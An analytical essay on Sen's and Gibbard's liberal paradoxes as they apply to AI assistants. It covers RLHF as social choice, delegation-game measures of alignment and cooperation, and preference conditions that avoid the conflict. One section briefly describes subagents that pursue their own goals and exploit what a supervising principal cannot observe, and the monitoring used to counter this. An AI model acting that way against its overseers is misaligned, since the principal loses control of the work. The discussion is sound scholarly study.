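Two examples with hand-picked rankings don't show how many systems of rights have the problem. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, looked for general conditions. They distinguished the different senses in which rights and the Pareto criterion can be inconsistent, and identified properties of a game form that cause the inconsistency under different kinds of equilibrium. According to Suzumura and Yoshihara, the paper showed that several natural variants of Sen's impossibility hold when rights are game forms.

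Peleg derives one such variant from their results under a weak condition. A person can *veto* an outcome if some action of theirs rules it out whatever everyone else does. If two people can each veto the same outcome, then for some preferences the game has a Nash equilibrium with a Pareto-dominated result.

Suppose two friends would both love to meet at a party, and neither cares what happens otherwise. Each can veto the meeting by staying at home. If one stays at home, the other gains nothing by going, so both staying at home is an equilibrium even though both would prefer to meet. The same argument works for any outcome that two people can each veto, since we can always pick preferences under which everyone wants that outcome and is indifferent among the rest.

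Practically any system that gives two people independent choices meets this condition. When Prude and Lewd each have a copy, either can veto any of the four outcomes by doing the opposite with his own copy. But the theorem is weaker than the prisoner's dilemma, because it shows only that a bad equilibrium exists for some preferences. The friends also have a good equilibrium, in which both go to the party, and a phone call would probably let them reach it. A call wouldn't help Prude and Lewd, because their only equilibrium is the bad one.

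One way to weaken the Pareto principle is to require only that society choose an outcome when everybody ranks it first. This removes the conflict for a planner who ranks outcomes, but not for agents who act on their own and respond to each other. Prude and Lewd have different first choices, so the weaker requirement doesn't affect them, and Peleg notes that it is easy to construct rules that satisfy both it and minimal liberalism. He then proves that agents cannot carry out any such rule by playing a game. Whatever actions each agent is permitted, the equilibrium outcomes fail to match what the rule selects for at least one combination of preferences.

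Other results show that a careful choice of rights can avoid the conflict. *Liberalism, efficiency, and stability* (van Hees, 1999) proves that when individuals have maximal freedom, in van Hees's sense, at least one Nash equilibrium has a Pareto-optimal outcome. Prude and Lewd have no such equilibrium, so a free choice about one's own copy can't amount to maximal freedom in that sense. *Negative Freedom and the Liberal Paradoxes* (van Hees, 2000) describes the game-theoretic versions of Sen's and Gibbard's paradoxes as a tension between freedom and the combination of Pareto optimality and stability, and argues that a suitable definition of negative freedom removes it. *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions* (Peleg, Peters and Storcken, 2001) studies game forms that have an equilibrium whatever people's preferences are. But giving each person an assistant and control of their own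 affairs doesn't automatically give them the kind of rights these results require.

### Mishra's argument for narrower alignment

The best-known attempt to apply Sen's theorem to AI concerns the training of a single model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats these people as voters and the finished model as society's choice. If two of them each have a private preference that the model should respect, by Sen's theorem no method can always respect both preferences and always satisfy the Pareto principle. Mishra concludes that developers can't use RLHF to align one model with everybody and should instead build models for narrower groups of users.

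His statement of the theorem is close to Sen's. He writes about choices from a set of outcomes instead of social rankings, which makes no difference to the argument. But he requires only that two people each have some protected pair, and his formula protects each pair in only one direction. If the pair is (*x*, *y*) and the person prefers *x*, society may not choose *y*, but if the person prefers *y*, the formula does not restrict the choice.

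Taken literally, this makes the theorem false. Suppose two people have the same protected pair (*x*, *y*). Society could avoid *y* whenever either person prefers *x*, and pick another outcome that isn't Pareto-dominated. With finitely many outcomes, this is always possible. If *x* is not dominated, society can pick *x*. If it is, some undominated outcome is better than *x* for everyone, and that outcome can't be *y*, because one of the two people prefers *x* to *y*.

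Peleg's version of Sen's condition includes the missing requirement that the two protected pairs have different first members and different second members. Mishra's argument also works if protection runs in both directions, as his description in words suggests. So the slip is only in the formula and can be repaired.

His worked example has a bigger problem. Two people, A and B, judge three outputs about a political party X: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not, and (3) the matter is complicated. A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets private preferences settle two comparisons, putting output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3. (He assigns both decisions to B, but his reason for the first is about A, so he probably meant to assign one to each.) He then says the result is inconsistent.

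These preferences don't produce Sen's circle. A and B agree only that output 3 is better than output 1, and the private preferences already put them in that order. Society can choose output 2, which violates nobody's right and is not Pareto-dominated, since it is B's favourite. To get Sen's circle, B's ranking would have to be 1, 2, 3. Both would then prefer output 1 to output 2, and the three comparisons would form a circle. But B's favourite would then be an output that contradicts what B wants to assert, and it's not obvious why anyone would have that preference.

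The example is hard to repair because a single public output doesn't fall within any one person's personal sphere. Prude's right concerns what Prude reads. If a model gives everyone the same answer about party X, neither A nor B has an obvious claim to decide what that answer is. Mishra's better example is an imagined classroom user who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist. What appears on that user's own screen could well belong to their personal sphere.

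Mishra also draws a stronger conclusion than Sen's theorem supports when he writes that any agent built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some dimension. Under the theorem, every method must break at least one of the conditions for some combination of preferences. Many combinations create no conflict, and when one does, the developer could give up the Pareto principle and respect both private preferences.

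### Would a separate model for each group help?

Mishra's remedy could still be right, even if his example doesn't support it. In a very like-minded group, the rankings that cause trouble may never come up. Making the group small is not enough, though, because Sen's theorem applies to any group of two or more, so only a group of one would be safe from it. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay by aashishreddy about Mishra's paper, goes this far and recommends individually tailored AIs "while mitigating potential externalities". An externality is an effect on people outside a decision, so this qualification covers everything that went wrong for Prude and Lewd.

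Separate models work when people care only about what their own model does for them. The student in Mishra's classroom can have a model that avoids the language in question, and classmates who only look at their own screens lose nothing. But a single model that gave each student a different answer would do just as well, because the benefit comes from giving people separate answers, which may not require separate models.

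It's different when people care about what other people's models do. Prude's and Lewd's assistants each serve only one person, which is the narrowest alignment possible, and both men still get their third choice when they could have had their second. A and B would be in the same position as Ana and Ben if each had a personal model that posted about party X in a neighbourhood forum, and each minded the other's posts more than they enjoyed their own.

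A shared system that controls both actions can avoid a result that all its users reject. It could keep both A and B out of the forum, have Prude read while Lewd does not, or put Mia and Leo in white and leave them there. But it sometimes has to overrule a person on something they consider private. Separate systems never have to do this, but they can't guarantee that their users avoid such a result. Splitting one model into many therefore moves the conflict from training to the interaction between the finished systems. A developer would have trouble noticing it there, because each model would pass a test of whether it satisfies its own user.

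## How much of the loss comes from disloyalty and how much from failed cooperation?

Developers who learn that their users are getting poor results could make each agent follow its own user more closely, or they could help the agents cooperate. Making the agents more loyal would not help Ana and Ben, whose assistants are already perfectly loyal. Most real agents are not perfectly loyal, so it helps to know whether disloyalty or failed cooperation is doing more harm.

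Sourbut and colleagues introduced *delegation games* to separate the loss caused by disloyalty from the loss caused by failed cooperation. A delegation game has several principals, one agent for each, and a list of the actions open to each agent. Each combination of actions gives a payoff to every principal and every agent. Only the agents act, and they act on their own payoffs. An agent's payoffs describe what its choices favour and need not involve any feelings. The principals' *welfare* is the average of their payoffs, and their loss is the gap between the highest welfare available and the welfare they get.

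### Two self-driving cars

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each take a passenger by motorway or along the beachfront. A car values the motorway at 6 and the beachfront at 2. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have tastes of their own:

| First car / second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
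| Motorway / motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway / beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront / motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront / beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

The motorway is the dominant choice for both cars, so both take it, and the passengers get a total of 5 when they could have had 10. If the first car instead shares its passenger's preferences, it takes the beachfront when the other car is on the motorway, because its passenger gets 4 there instead of 2. The total rises to 10, so one loyal car recovers the whole loss without any communication between the cars.

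The same test gives the opposite result for Ana and Ben. Their total is −2, the lowest of the four cells, when 0 was available. Replacing their assistants with loyal ones would recover none of this loss, because the assistants were already loyal.

Better cooperation between the two original cars would be a less reliable fix. Their own total is highest, at 8, whenever they take different roads, so they have no reason to prefer either assignment of cars to roads, but the passengers get 10 under one assignment and 6 under the other.

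### Measuring loyalty

An agent can fail its principal because it favours different outcomes or because it is bad at reaching the outcomes it favours. Sourbut and colleagues measure these separately, as *individual alignment* and *individual capability*.

To compare a principal's preferences with an agent's, we first have to put their payoffs on a common scale, because multiplying all of Ana's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, would not change what she prefers. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average payoff from each payoff, then divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. Ana's four payoffs (−1, +1, −2 and 0) average −0.5, and subtracting that leaves −0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The squares of these sum to 5, so they divide each by √5, or about 2.24.

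If *p* stands for a principal's standardised payoffs, *a* for the agent's, and ‖ ‖ for size, then individual alignment is

IA = 1 − ½‖*p* − *a*‖.

An agent's score is 1 when its preferences are identical to its principal's and 0 when they are opposite. Ana's and Ben's assistants each have exactly their principal's preferences, so both score 1. Sourbut and colleagues calculate scores of 1/3 and 5/6 for the cars, using a slightly different measure of size. The first car, which is less loyal, was also the one that had to be replaced.

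Individual capability depends on how well an agent responds to what the others do:

IC = (payoff it gets − worst it could get) / (best it could get − worst it could get).

Here the other agents' actions stay fixed, and the payoffs are the agent's own. Ana's assistant always takes the better of its two actions, so it scores 1. If it forgot to post one time in ten, it would score 0.9.

Agents can score high on this measure and still achieve very little. Two agents might each get 99% of what the other's action leaves available, even when that is almost nothing. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any margin of error, however small, there is a game in which perfect play gives everyone their best payoff but play within that margin can leave everyone close to their worst.

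### Measuring cooperation

*Collective alignment* measures how similar the agents' preferences are to each other. To compute it, we add up the agents' payoffs, after subtracting each agent's average, and divide by the sum of their sizes. The result, μ, represents the preferences of an imaginary agent that cares about everyone. Collective alignment depends on how far each real agent is from this imaginary one:

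CA = 1 − Σ (*m*ᵢ / Σ*m*ⱼ) ‖μ − *a*ᵢ‖,

where *m*ᵢ is the size of agent *i*'s payoffs, so agents with larger payoffs count for more. The score is 1 if all the agents have identical preferences. It is 0 if one agent's gain is always an equal loss for the other.

For Ana's and Ben's assistants, CA is 1 − √0.9, or about 0.05. It is this close to 0 because Ana and Ben agree only that an empty feed is better than a full one, and each one's favourite outcome is the other's least favourite.

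Low collective alignment limits how well things can go even with perfect cooperation. If Ana and Ben could each have their favourite outcome at once, their average payoff would be +1, but the best available average is 0. No agent could close that gap, because Ana and Ben want incompatible outcomes. They actually get −1, and the additional loss comes from their agents' failure to cooperate.

*Collective capability* records this second gap. If *B* is the highest average payoff the agents could reach and *E* is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, then for agents that make no individual errors

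CC = (average they reach − *E*) / (*B* − *E*).

For Ana's and Ben's assistants, *B* is 0 and *E* is −1. Their result is −1, so they score 0 on this measure, which is the one that shows their failure. If both had held back, they would have scored 1.

Two very capable assistants could still score 0 if they had no way to make a binding promise. This is because Sourbut and colleagues count anything that helps agents cooperate as part of collective capability, including communication, commitments, norms and institutions. They also consider treating such aids as extra actions within the game. In a true prisoner's dilemma, defecting would then be the only sensible choice, and nobody could blame the agents for it. They reject this approach because it mixes up what agents want with how well they cooperate. Whether Ana's and Ben's assistants lacked an ability or an opportunity therefore depends partly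 on how these aids are classified.

Similar preferences don't guarantee a good outcome either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between $2 and $100. It pays both owners the lower claim, but if the claims differ, it adds $2 for the owner who claimed less and subtracts $2 for the other. The owners' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so they want nearly the same thing. But if both plan to claim $100, each would do better by claiming $99. If both plan to claim $99, each would do better with $98, and so on, until the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Sourbut and colleagues use a family of games like this one to show that collective alignment can approach 1 while nearly all the possible welfare is lost.

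### Why loyal agents that cooperate can still lose welfare

Suppose Ana's assistant records her payoffs in smaller units, which triples every number. It still has exactly her preferences, and its individual alignment is still 1. Suppose also that the two assistants cooperate perfectly, which in this framework means that they maximise the total of their own payoffs. They will post only Ana's photos, because that gives them 3 − 2 = 1 and an empty feed gives them 0. Ana then gets +1 and Ben gets −2, a total of −1, whereas an empty feed would have given a total of 0.

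Sourbut and colleagues call this a problem of *calibration*. For each pair, they divide the size of the principal's payoffs by the size of the agent's. The ratio is 1/3 for Ana and 1 for Ben. They prove that agents who are perfectly loyal, make no errors and cooperate fully always reach an outcome that is not Pareto-dominated for their principals. If the ratios are all equal, the outcome also has the highest possible welfare.

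The first part holds because a loyal agent's payoffs are its principal's payoffs in different units. If another outcome were better for every principal, it would also be better for every agent, and the agents' total would be higher. No such outcome exists, because the agents have already chosen the one with the highest total.

It's odd to call the deal above cooperation from Ben's point of view. He gets −2 from it but would have got −1 if both assistants had posted, so a loyal assistant that was free to refuse would have done so. Maximising a total is a stricter goal than finding a deal that benefits everybody, and it can require sacrifices that no loyal agent would agree to.

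The example also shows that an outcome can involve a loss of welfare without everyone rejecting it. Having only her photos online is Ana's favourite outcome, so it isn't Pareto-dominated, even though total welfare is lower than it could have been. But every Pareto-dominated outcome involves some loss of welfare, because if everyone prefers another outcome, that outcome has a higher total.

Welfare also depends on how much weight we give each person's payoffs, as it does with a shared assistant. If we counted Ana's payoffs three times as heavily as Ben's, posting only Ana's photos would be the best result instead of a loss, but no weighting could make posting both sets the best result.

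### The bound on lost welfare

The paper's main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss, *L*:

*L* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *M*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*E* − *F*) + (1 − CC)(*B* − *E*)] + *R*.

The first term accounts for disloyalty. In it, *n* is the number of principals, *M*ᵢ is the size of principal *i*'s payoffs, and *K* is a constant that depends on how we measure size, which we can set to 1 for the measure used here.

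The expression in square brackets is what the agents lose by their own standards. *F* is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium once we allow for individual errors, so *E* − *F* is the loss from those errors. The rest of the bracket is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor *r* converts the agents' units into the principals' and lies between the smallest and largest calibration ratios. *R* is a remainder for poor calibration, and it is zero if the ratios are all equal or the agents all have the same preferences.

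Perfect loyalty removes only the first term. For Ana and Ben, that term is already 0. *E* and *F* are both −1, *r* is 1 and *R* is 0, so the ceiling is (1 − 0) × (0 − (−1)) = 1. Their average payoff is −1 instead of 0, so the actual loss is also 1, and all of it comes from the cooperation term.

A second bound covers the gap that comes from the principals' conflicting preferences. The gap between everyone getting their favourite outcome at once and the best available outcome is at most (*K*Σ*m*ᵢ/*n*)(1 − CA). For Ana and Ben, the bound is about 2.1 and the actual gap is 1.

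We usually can't use these formulas to work out how much of a loss comes from each source, because a ceiling may be far above the real figure. Suppose Ana and Ben each had an assistant that disliked posting and ignored its principal's wishes. Each assistant would have an individual alignment of about 0.15. Neither would post, so Ana and Ben would each get 0 and lose nothing. The theorem would allow a loss of 7.6 from disloyalty, although they would lose only 1 even in the worst of the four outcomes.

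So disloyal agents can sometimes do better for their principals than loyal ones. Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all of the problems they measure as "both necessary and sufficient" for good outcomes, but only "in general". If any of the problems remains unsolved, a good outcome isn't guaranteed, but it can still happen by luck. To find out how much loss disloyalty causes in a particular case, it is more informative to work out what loyal agents would have done in the same situation, as we did with the cars.

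### Testing the measures on random games

The paper's experiments used computer-generated games, not actual AI agents. For each game, the researchers drew random payoffs for the principals and adjusted them to reach a chosen level of collective alignment. They then gave each agent payoffs with a chosen level of alignment to its principal. Finally, they averaged the principals' welfare over every combination of actions that fitted the chosen capabilities.

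The games in the main experiment had about ten outcomes each. The researchers held three of the four measures at 0.9, varied the other, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to coordination being easy in small games. Collective alignment also limited the welfare the principals could reach when everything else went well.

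They then repeated the exercise with about 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, holding the other three measures at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The overall pattern held, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were lower. A separate set of 100,000 simulated games confirmed that unequal calibration ratios can leave the principals with a loss even when the agents are perfectly aligned and lose nothing by their own standards. The results are curves, with no single figure for how accurately the measures predict welfare.

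Some of the upward trend follows from the experiments' design. Raising collective capability removes from the list the combinations that are worst for the agents, and when the agents are 0.9 aligned with their principals, this usually helps the principals too. The experiments therefore support the mathematics more than any claim about real assistants. Because the payoffs are random, the experiments also don't show how often people's preferences resemble Ana and Ben's.

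In practice, developers don't have the full table of payoffs, so the paper also tests how well the measures can be estimated from a sample of outcomes. The researchers used 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability because it can be estimated by comparing the payoffs of principals and agents in the sampled outcomes. Estimating capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, which they may never show. Sourbut and colleagues plot the size of the errors but don't say how many observations would be enough.

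The paper's estimate of collective capability, which is meant as an upper limit, is the lowest observed welfare divided by the highest, after any adjustment needed to keep payoffs from being negative. If Ana's and Ben's assistants both post every day, the lowest and highest welfare are the same, so the estimate is 1, but the true value is 0. The method is guaranteed to work only if the agents eventually produce every outcome their abilities allow, and agents with a dominant action have no reason to do so.

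The framework has other limits. It requires numerical payoffs that we can compare between people, whereas Ana and Ben's basic problem needed only their rankings. The scores also depend on how we measure the size of payoffs. If we used the largest single payoff after centring, as the paper does for the cars, Ana and Ben's collective alignment would be exactly 0 instead of 0.05. The experiments cover only agents that don't randomise, because finding every approximate equilibrium with randomisation is impractical in a large game. In the model, every principal has exactly one agent and takes no actions, which excludes users who step in halfway through or give the same job to two assistants.

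### Agents that depart from one principal's goal

Much of the worry about groups of AI agents is about disloyalty. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider a supervisor that splits a task among specialised agents and combines their answers. The supervisor, which may itself be an AI system, is the only principal. It can't see everything its agents have read or how they reached their answers. If an agent also has its own goals, it can exploit what the supervisor can't see. They call the resulting gap between what the principal intended and what the system does *agency loss*.

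Economists distinguish two ways this can happen. In *adverse selection*, an agent hides something about itself before it gets the job, as a seller might hide a used car's defects. In *moral hazard*, an agent does something the principal can't observe after getting the job, as an employee might slack off when the boss is away. Rauba and colleagues recommend the remedies economists have developed for these problems, such as screening agents before giving them work, monitoring them, and rewarding good results.

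They illustrate the last of these with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds; otherwise the find is worth $500. They claim that a $100 bonus for a good find would make the miner work hard and raise the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. But with the payoffs they give, the bonus would have to be at least $900, because the miner's utility from a wage is its square root and hard work reduces his utility by 10. The owner's expected profit would then fall to $900, so he would do better to let the miner slack off. The general point still holds, since a bonus can pay for itself when effort is less unpleasant or more productive, but this owner would have to accept some agency loss.

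Monitoring and bonuses would not help Ana and Ben if each used them on their own assistant, because each assistant already does the best it can for its principal by posting. An outsider with power over both assistants could change the result, for example by charging 1.5 units for each set of photos. Posting would then cost each principal more than it gains them, so neither assistant would post. But the outsider would have to act for Ana and Ben together, whereas the supervisor in Rauba and colleagues' model protects only its own goal.

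*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise treats principal-agent theory and research on multi-agent systems as explaining different parts of the delegation problem. Fixing one part can make the other worse. Stricter monitoring would make the two assistants that disliked posting serve Ana and Ben faithfully, and Ana and Ben would each go from 0 to −1.

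## Which preferences make the conflict possible?

Ana and Ben would have no problem if neither minded seeing the other's photos. Both would post and get +1, the best possible result for each. Prude and Lewd would also have no problem if each cared only about his own reading. Prude would not read the book, Lewd would, and both would have what they wanted.

So the conflict requires nosy preferences, but many nosy preferences are harmless. Anyone who hopes to avoid the conflict has to know which ones are harmful, whether they plan to assume that those are rare or to build agents that refuse to act on them.

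### How nosy does each person have to be?

In Sen's example, society starts at "Prude reads". Prude uses his right, and society moves to "no one reads". Lewd then uses his right, and society moves to "Lewd reads". Finally, both men agree to move back to "Prude reads". The first and last moves each make Prude better off, yet he ends where he started, so Lewd's decision must have made him worse off.

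The same reasoning applies to everyone in a circle built from rights and unanimous wishes. A person's own decisions and the moves everyone wants always lead to outcomes that person prefers. Since the circle ends where it began, someone else's decision must lead to an outcome they like less. Piggins and Salerno (2016), in *Sen cycles and externalities*, prove that this holds even for bystanders who have nothing to decide. The circle therefore can't form if there is even one person whom other people's decisions never make worse off.

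This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Pareto principle in Sen's theorem applies only when everyone strictly gains. Suppose Fay joins Ana and Ben. She enjoys posting and never looks at other people's photos. An empty feed is no longer better for all three, since Fay would lose her +1. But if only Ana and Ben stopped posting, they would both still gain and Fay would lose nothing.

Nosiness that runs in only one direction does not cause the conflict. A mother may hate her son's smoking, but if he doesn't care what she does, he gets his favourite outcome by smoking, and no alternative is better for both. Campbell and Kelly (1997), in *Sen's Theorem and Externalities*, study outcomes made up of everyone's separate choices and find that the conflict depends on a special cycle of nosy preferences. It cannot arise if the people can be numbered so that each is nosy only about people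 with higher numbers.

According to a theorem in Saari and Petron's *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (2006), everyone in a Sen circle suffers at least one *strong negative externality*. A decision between two outcomes causes one if it goes against somebody's ranking and that person ranks at least one other outcome between the two. Lewd's decision to read takes Prude from his first choice to his last, past "Prude reads", and Prude's decision not to read does the same to Lewd, past "Lewd reads".

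Piggins and Salerno found that the theorem needs two qualifications. It covers people who make one of the decisions in the circle, but not every bystander, and it assumes that nobody ranks two outcomes as equal. If ties are possible, each decision-maker suffers either one strong externality or at least two weak ones, where no other outcome ranks between the two at stake. In one example with four people and five outcomes, nobody suffers a strong one.

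Whether a preference is "strong" here depends on which outcomes are being ranked, not on how intensely it is felt. If a library added an abridged edition of the book, Prude would have more outcomes to rank, and one of his weak preferences could become strong without any change in how he felt.

Saari and Petron suggest letting people decide only when their choice causes no strong externality, and they prove that this prevents circles. They compare it to noise laws, which authorities enforce only when somebody complains. Under this rule, neither Ana nor Ben would have a right to post, because each one's posting moves the other to an outcome two places lower in their ranking. The remaining rights would come close to what Sen called an "empty box".

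### Conditions that prevent the conflict

A preference about one's own affairs is *unconditional* if it stays the same whatever other people do. Ana wants her photos online whether or not Ben's are. *Aggregation* defines preferences as *separable* if whether a person wants to add something to a bundle never depends on what else is in it. Ana's preferences are also separable, because her payoff is a sum of +1 if her own photos are online and −2 if Ben's are.

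Unconditional preferences remove Gibbard's paradox. Mia's assistant kept switching shirts because she wanted white when Leo wore white and blue when he wore blue. If she always preferred white, her assistant would switch to white at most once. When every step in a circle is a switch of someone's own shirt, anyone who switches must later switch back, and nobody with an unconditional preference would agree to that.

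Unconditional preferences do not remove Sen's paradox, as the case of Ana and Ben shows. An unconditional preference gives an agent a dominant action, so the agents settle quickly, but the outcome may be one both principals reject. *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* (Dougherty and Edward, 2022) likewise defines a form of unconditional preferences that rules out cycles as long as the Pareto principle is not applied.

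J. H. Blau proposed a different condition in 1975. A person *meddles* if they oppose somebody else's decision more strongly than they favour their own. This definition requires only rankings, because Blau counted one preference as stronger than another if it spans the other in the ranking. Prude meddles because Lewd's decision is between Prude's first and last choices, and that gap spans the one between the first and second choices at stake in Prude's own decision.

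When two people control one pair each, a Sen circle requires both of them to meddle. Around the circle, each person gains at their own decision and at every unanimous step, and can lose only at the other person's decision, so that one loss must cancel all their gains. Ana meddles because she gains 1 from her own photos and loses 2 from Ben's, but she would not if she lost only 0.5 from his.

Mia and Leo also meddle if we apply the condition to every pair they control. When both are in white, Leo's switch to blue takes Mia from her first choice to her third. That drop includes the gap between her second and third choices, which are matching him and not matching him once he is in blue. So banning meddling would also have prevented their endless switching.

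But the condition fails once there are three people. Suppose three friends each gain 1 from posting and lose 0.6 for each other friend who posts. Nobody meddles, since 0.6 is less than 1. All three post, each gets −0.2, and all would have preferred an empty feed.

Gaertner and Krüger proposed a stricter condition, *self-supporting preferences*, in 1981. Roughly, a preference about one's own affairs is self-supporting if the person would keep it even when other things changed at the same time. Ana's preference isn't self-supporting, because she would give up posting if that kept Ben's photos offline. According to *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023), the condition is sufficient to avoid Sen's result and is similar to one of Dougherty and Edward's.

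That condition requires people's preferences about their own private matters to be independent of everything else. Dougherty and Edward prove that it rules out cycles with or without the Pareto principle. The condition is demanding, since in their illustration Prude would have to prefer Lewd being the only reader of the book to being the only reader himself.

Under a condition this strong, Ana would rank every outcome with her photos online above every outcome without them. If everyone had preferences like this, people deciding for themselves could never reach a result they all reject. Any other result would change at least one person's own choice, and that person would be worse off.

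| Condition | What it requires | Removes Sen's paradox? | Removes Gibbard's paradox? | Do Ana and Ben meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way nosiness | No two people, and no ring of people, mind each other's choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unconditional preferences | Wishes about one's own affairs don't depend on what others do | No | Yes | Yes |
| No meddling | Nobody opposes another's decision more strongly than they favour their own | Only for two people with one decision each | Only for two people with one decision each | No |
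| Self-supporting preferences | People stand by their own choice whatever else changes with it | Yes | Yes | No |

A rule can also let a person keep the right to the final word only if their preference is self-supporting. In *Alternative libertarian claims and Sen's paradox*, Krüger and Gaertner (1983) compare this rule with Gibbard's theory of waivable rights and a modified version of it. Under both versions of Gibbard's theory, other people can make somebody lose a right by misreporting their own preferences, but under the self-supporting rule they can't. This is an advantage when agents work from stated preferences, because a principal can easily exaggerate to get their way.

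### Mild annoyance among many people

The three friends' problem gets worse as the group grows. When *n* principals each gain 1 from posting and lose *c* for every other person who posts, they all post and each gets 1 − *c*(*n* − 1), against 0 with an empty feed. So everyone is worse off than if nobody had posted when

*c*(*n* − 1) > 1, or *n* > 1 + 1/*c*.

If *c* is 0.05, another person's photos bother someone one twentieth as much as posting pleases them. When two people both post, each gets 0.95, and both prefer this to an empty feed. With 21 people posting, each gets 0. With 22, each gets −0.05, and all of them would prefer that nobody had posted. If *c* is 0.01, it takes 102 people posting before they would all prefer an empty feed.

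Weak nosiness can therefore cause harm among many agents even though it causes none between two. A developer who tested these assistants in pairs would find nothing wrong with them. The problem would appear when the twenty-second person joined, even though the existing users' tastes had not changed.

None of the 22 people meddles or suffers a strong externality. Every payoff is a multiple of 0.05, and each new set of photos lowers everyone else's payoff by exactly 0.05, so no outcome can rank between the outcomes before and after someone else posts. Each person instead suffers 21 weak externalities, which is possible because of the ties that Piggins and Salerno allowed for. Saari and Petron's rule would therefore let all 22 people post.

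The strictest condition in the table also depends on group size. With up to 20 people, Ana would rank every outcome with her photos online above every outcome without them. With 21 she would be indifferent between a full feed and an empty one, and with 22 she would prefer the empty one. So we can't tell whether somebody's preferences are safe by asking only how they feel about one other person.

In the formula, each additional set of photos is as annoying as the last. If the feed showed only ten posts a day, the annoyance would stop growing, and a larger crowd might do no further harm. On a shared service that slows down under heavy use, the harm could grow faster than the number of users. The result also depends on how many people mind each other's photos. If only 22 of a thousand users mind, those 22 could still all gain by giving up posting together. Each would lose 1 and avoid 1.05 of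 annoyance, and the other 978 would lose nothing.

### How common are such preferences?

The conflict would be very rare between two people if their rankings were random and each person controlled only one pair of outcomes. Four outcomes can be ranked in 75 ways when ties are possible, so two people can have 75², or 5,625, combinations of rankings. Blau found that only 4 of these produce the conflict, as Dougherty and Edward report in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*. Cleo and Dan, who were looking for a flat, have one of these four combinations.

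Blau expected the conflict to be even rarer in larger groups, but in Dougherty and Edward's simulations it became more common. They placed 50 outcomes and each person's ideal point at random on a square, and assumed that people prefer outcomes closer to their ideal. They then gave each person the final say over randomly chosen pairs of outcomes. With one pair each, the conflict occurred in 1.5% of trials with 3 people, 27% with 41 and 70% with 60. With ten pairs each, it occurred in 68% of trials with 3 people and in nearly all trials with 41.

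Most of the increase comes from people's rights conflicting with each other, as in Gibbard's paradox, rather than from Sen's paradox. With 3 people, everybody agreed on about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of outcomes, but with 41 people they agreed on fewer than 4, so the Pareto principle applied to almost no pairs in large groups. The simulated rights also covered arbitrary pairs, which need not concern anyone's private life.

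In a more realistic version, three people each controlled one yes-or-no matter of their own, such as whether to sleep on their back, and the conditions clashed in 67% of trials. But the rankings were still random, and someone with a random ranking cares as much about a stranger's sleeping position as about their own. These figures therefore measure how often the conflict arises among extremely nosy people.

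For AI systems, *Aggregation* calls nosy preferences "ubiquitous", especially in content moderation. Its examples include not wanting others to see bomb-making instructions, wanting to keep other people's personal data private, and wanting to protect people from their own choices. The chapter gives no figures, and even a count of nosy instructions would not show how often the conflict arises, because that also depends on how many people give them and whether those people mind each other's choices.

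### Freedom that depends on other people's tastes

Suppose a survey found that hardly anybody minds what others post. Ana could then control her own photos without conflict, but only as long as her neighbours' preferences about other people's posts stayed weak. Some accounts of freedom make this dependence on her neighbours harder to accept than others do.

List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that avoiding the paradox by restricting preferences is "not easily available" to republicans such as Pettit. On the republican view, people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never wants to. A servant with a kind master is therefore still unfree. A right that works only because nobody happens to object to its use looks similar, so a republican would want it to hold even under the hostile preferences that cause the paradox.

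Someone who is satisfied as long as nobody actually interferes can rely more comfortably on mild tastes. But they still have to predict that nobody will interfere, and the threshold for large groups shows that this prediction can fail simply because the group grows.

### Agents that accept instructions only about their own principal

A developer could impose a restriction instead of hoping that one holds. For example, each assistant could accept instructions only about its principal's personal sphere. Ana could tell her assistant that she wants her photos online, but not that she dislikes seeing Ben's. Ben's instructions would be limited in the same way.

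Both assistants still post, so the restriction hasn't changed the outcome, but the conflict no longer appears in the submitted preferences. According to those preferences, the result is perfect because Ana and Ben each get what they asked for, even though their real preferences give them −1 each when they could have had 0.

Ana's dislike of Ben's photos never affected what her assistant did, so leaving it out of the submitted preferences couldn't have changed the outcome. But the omission makes the loss harder to find. An auditor who compared the results with the submitted preferences would see two satisfied users, and would have to ask Ana and Ben about the whole feed to learn that they were dissatisfied.

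The restriction does make a difference when a nosy preference affects what an agent does. Mia could no longer tell her assistant to match Leo. She and Leo would each have to name a colour, so the switching would stop and Gibbard's paradox would be gone. If she named white and he named blue, Leo would get his first choice and Mia her third. But if both named blue, they would still end up with a result they both reject, because both rank it below "both in white".

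In other cases the restriction could make things worse. If Ana's and Ben's assistants had some way to make a binding deal, they could agree that neither would post. Assistants that didn't know about the annoyance would have no reason to propose this. The restriction would also block instructions that most people would consider reasonable, such as a mother's request that her assistant help her son stop smoking. (Whether a nosy preference should count at all is a separate question.)

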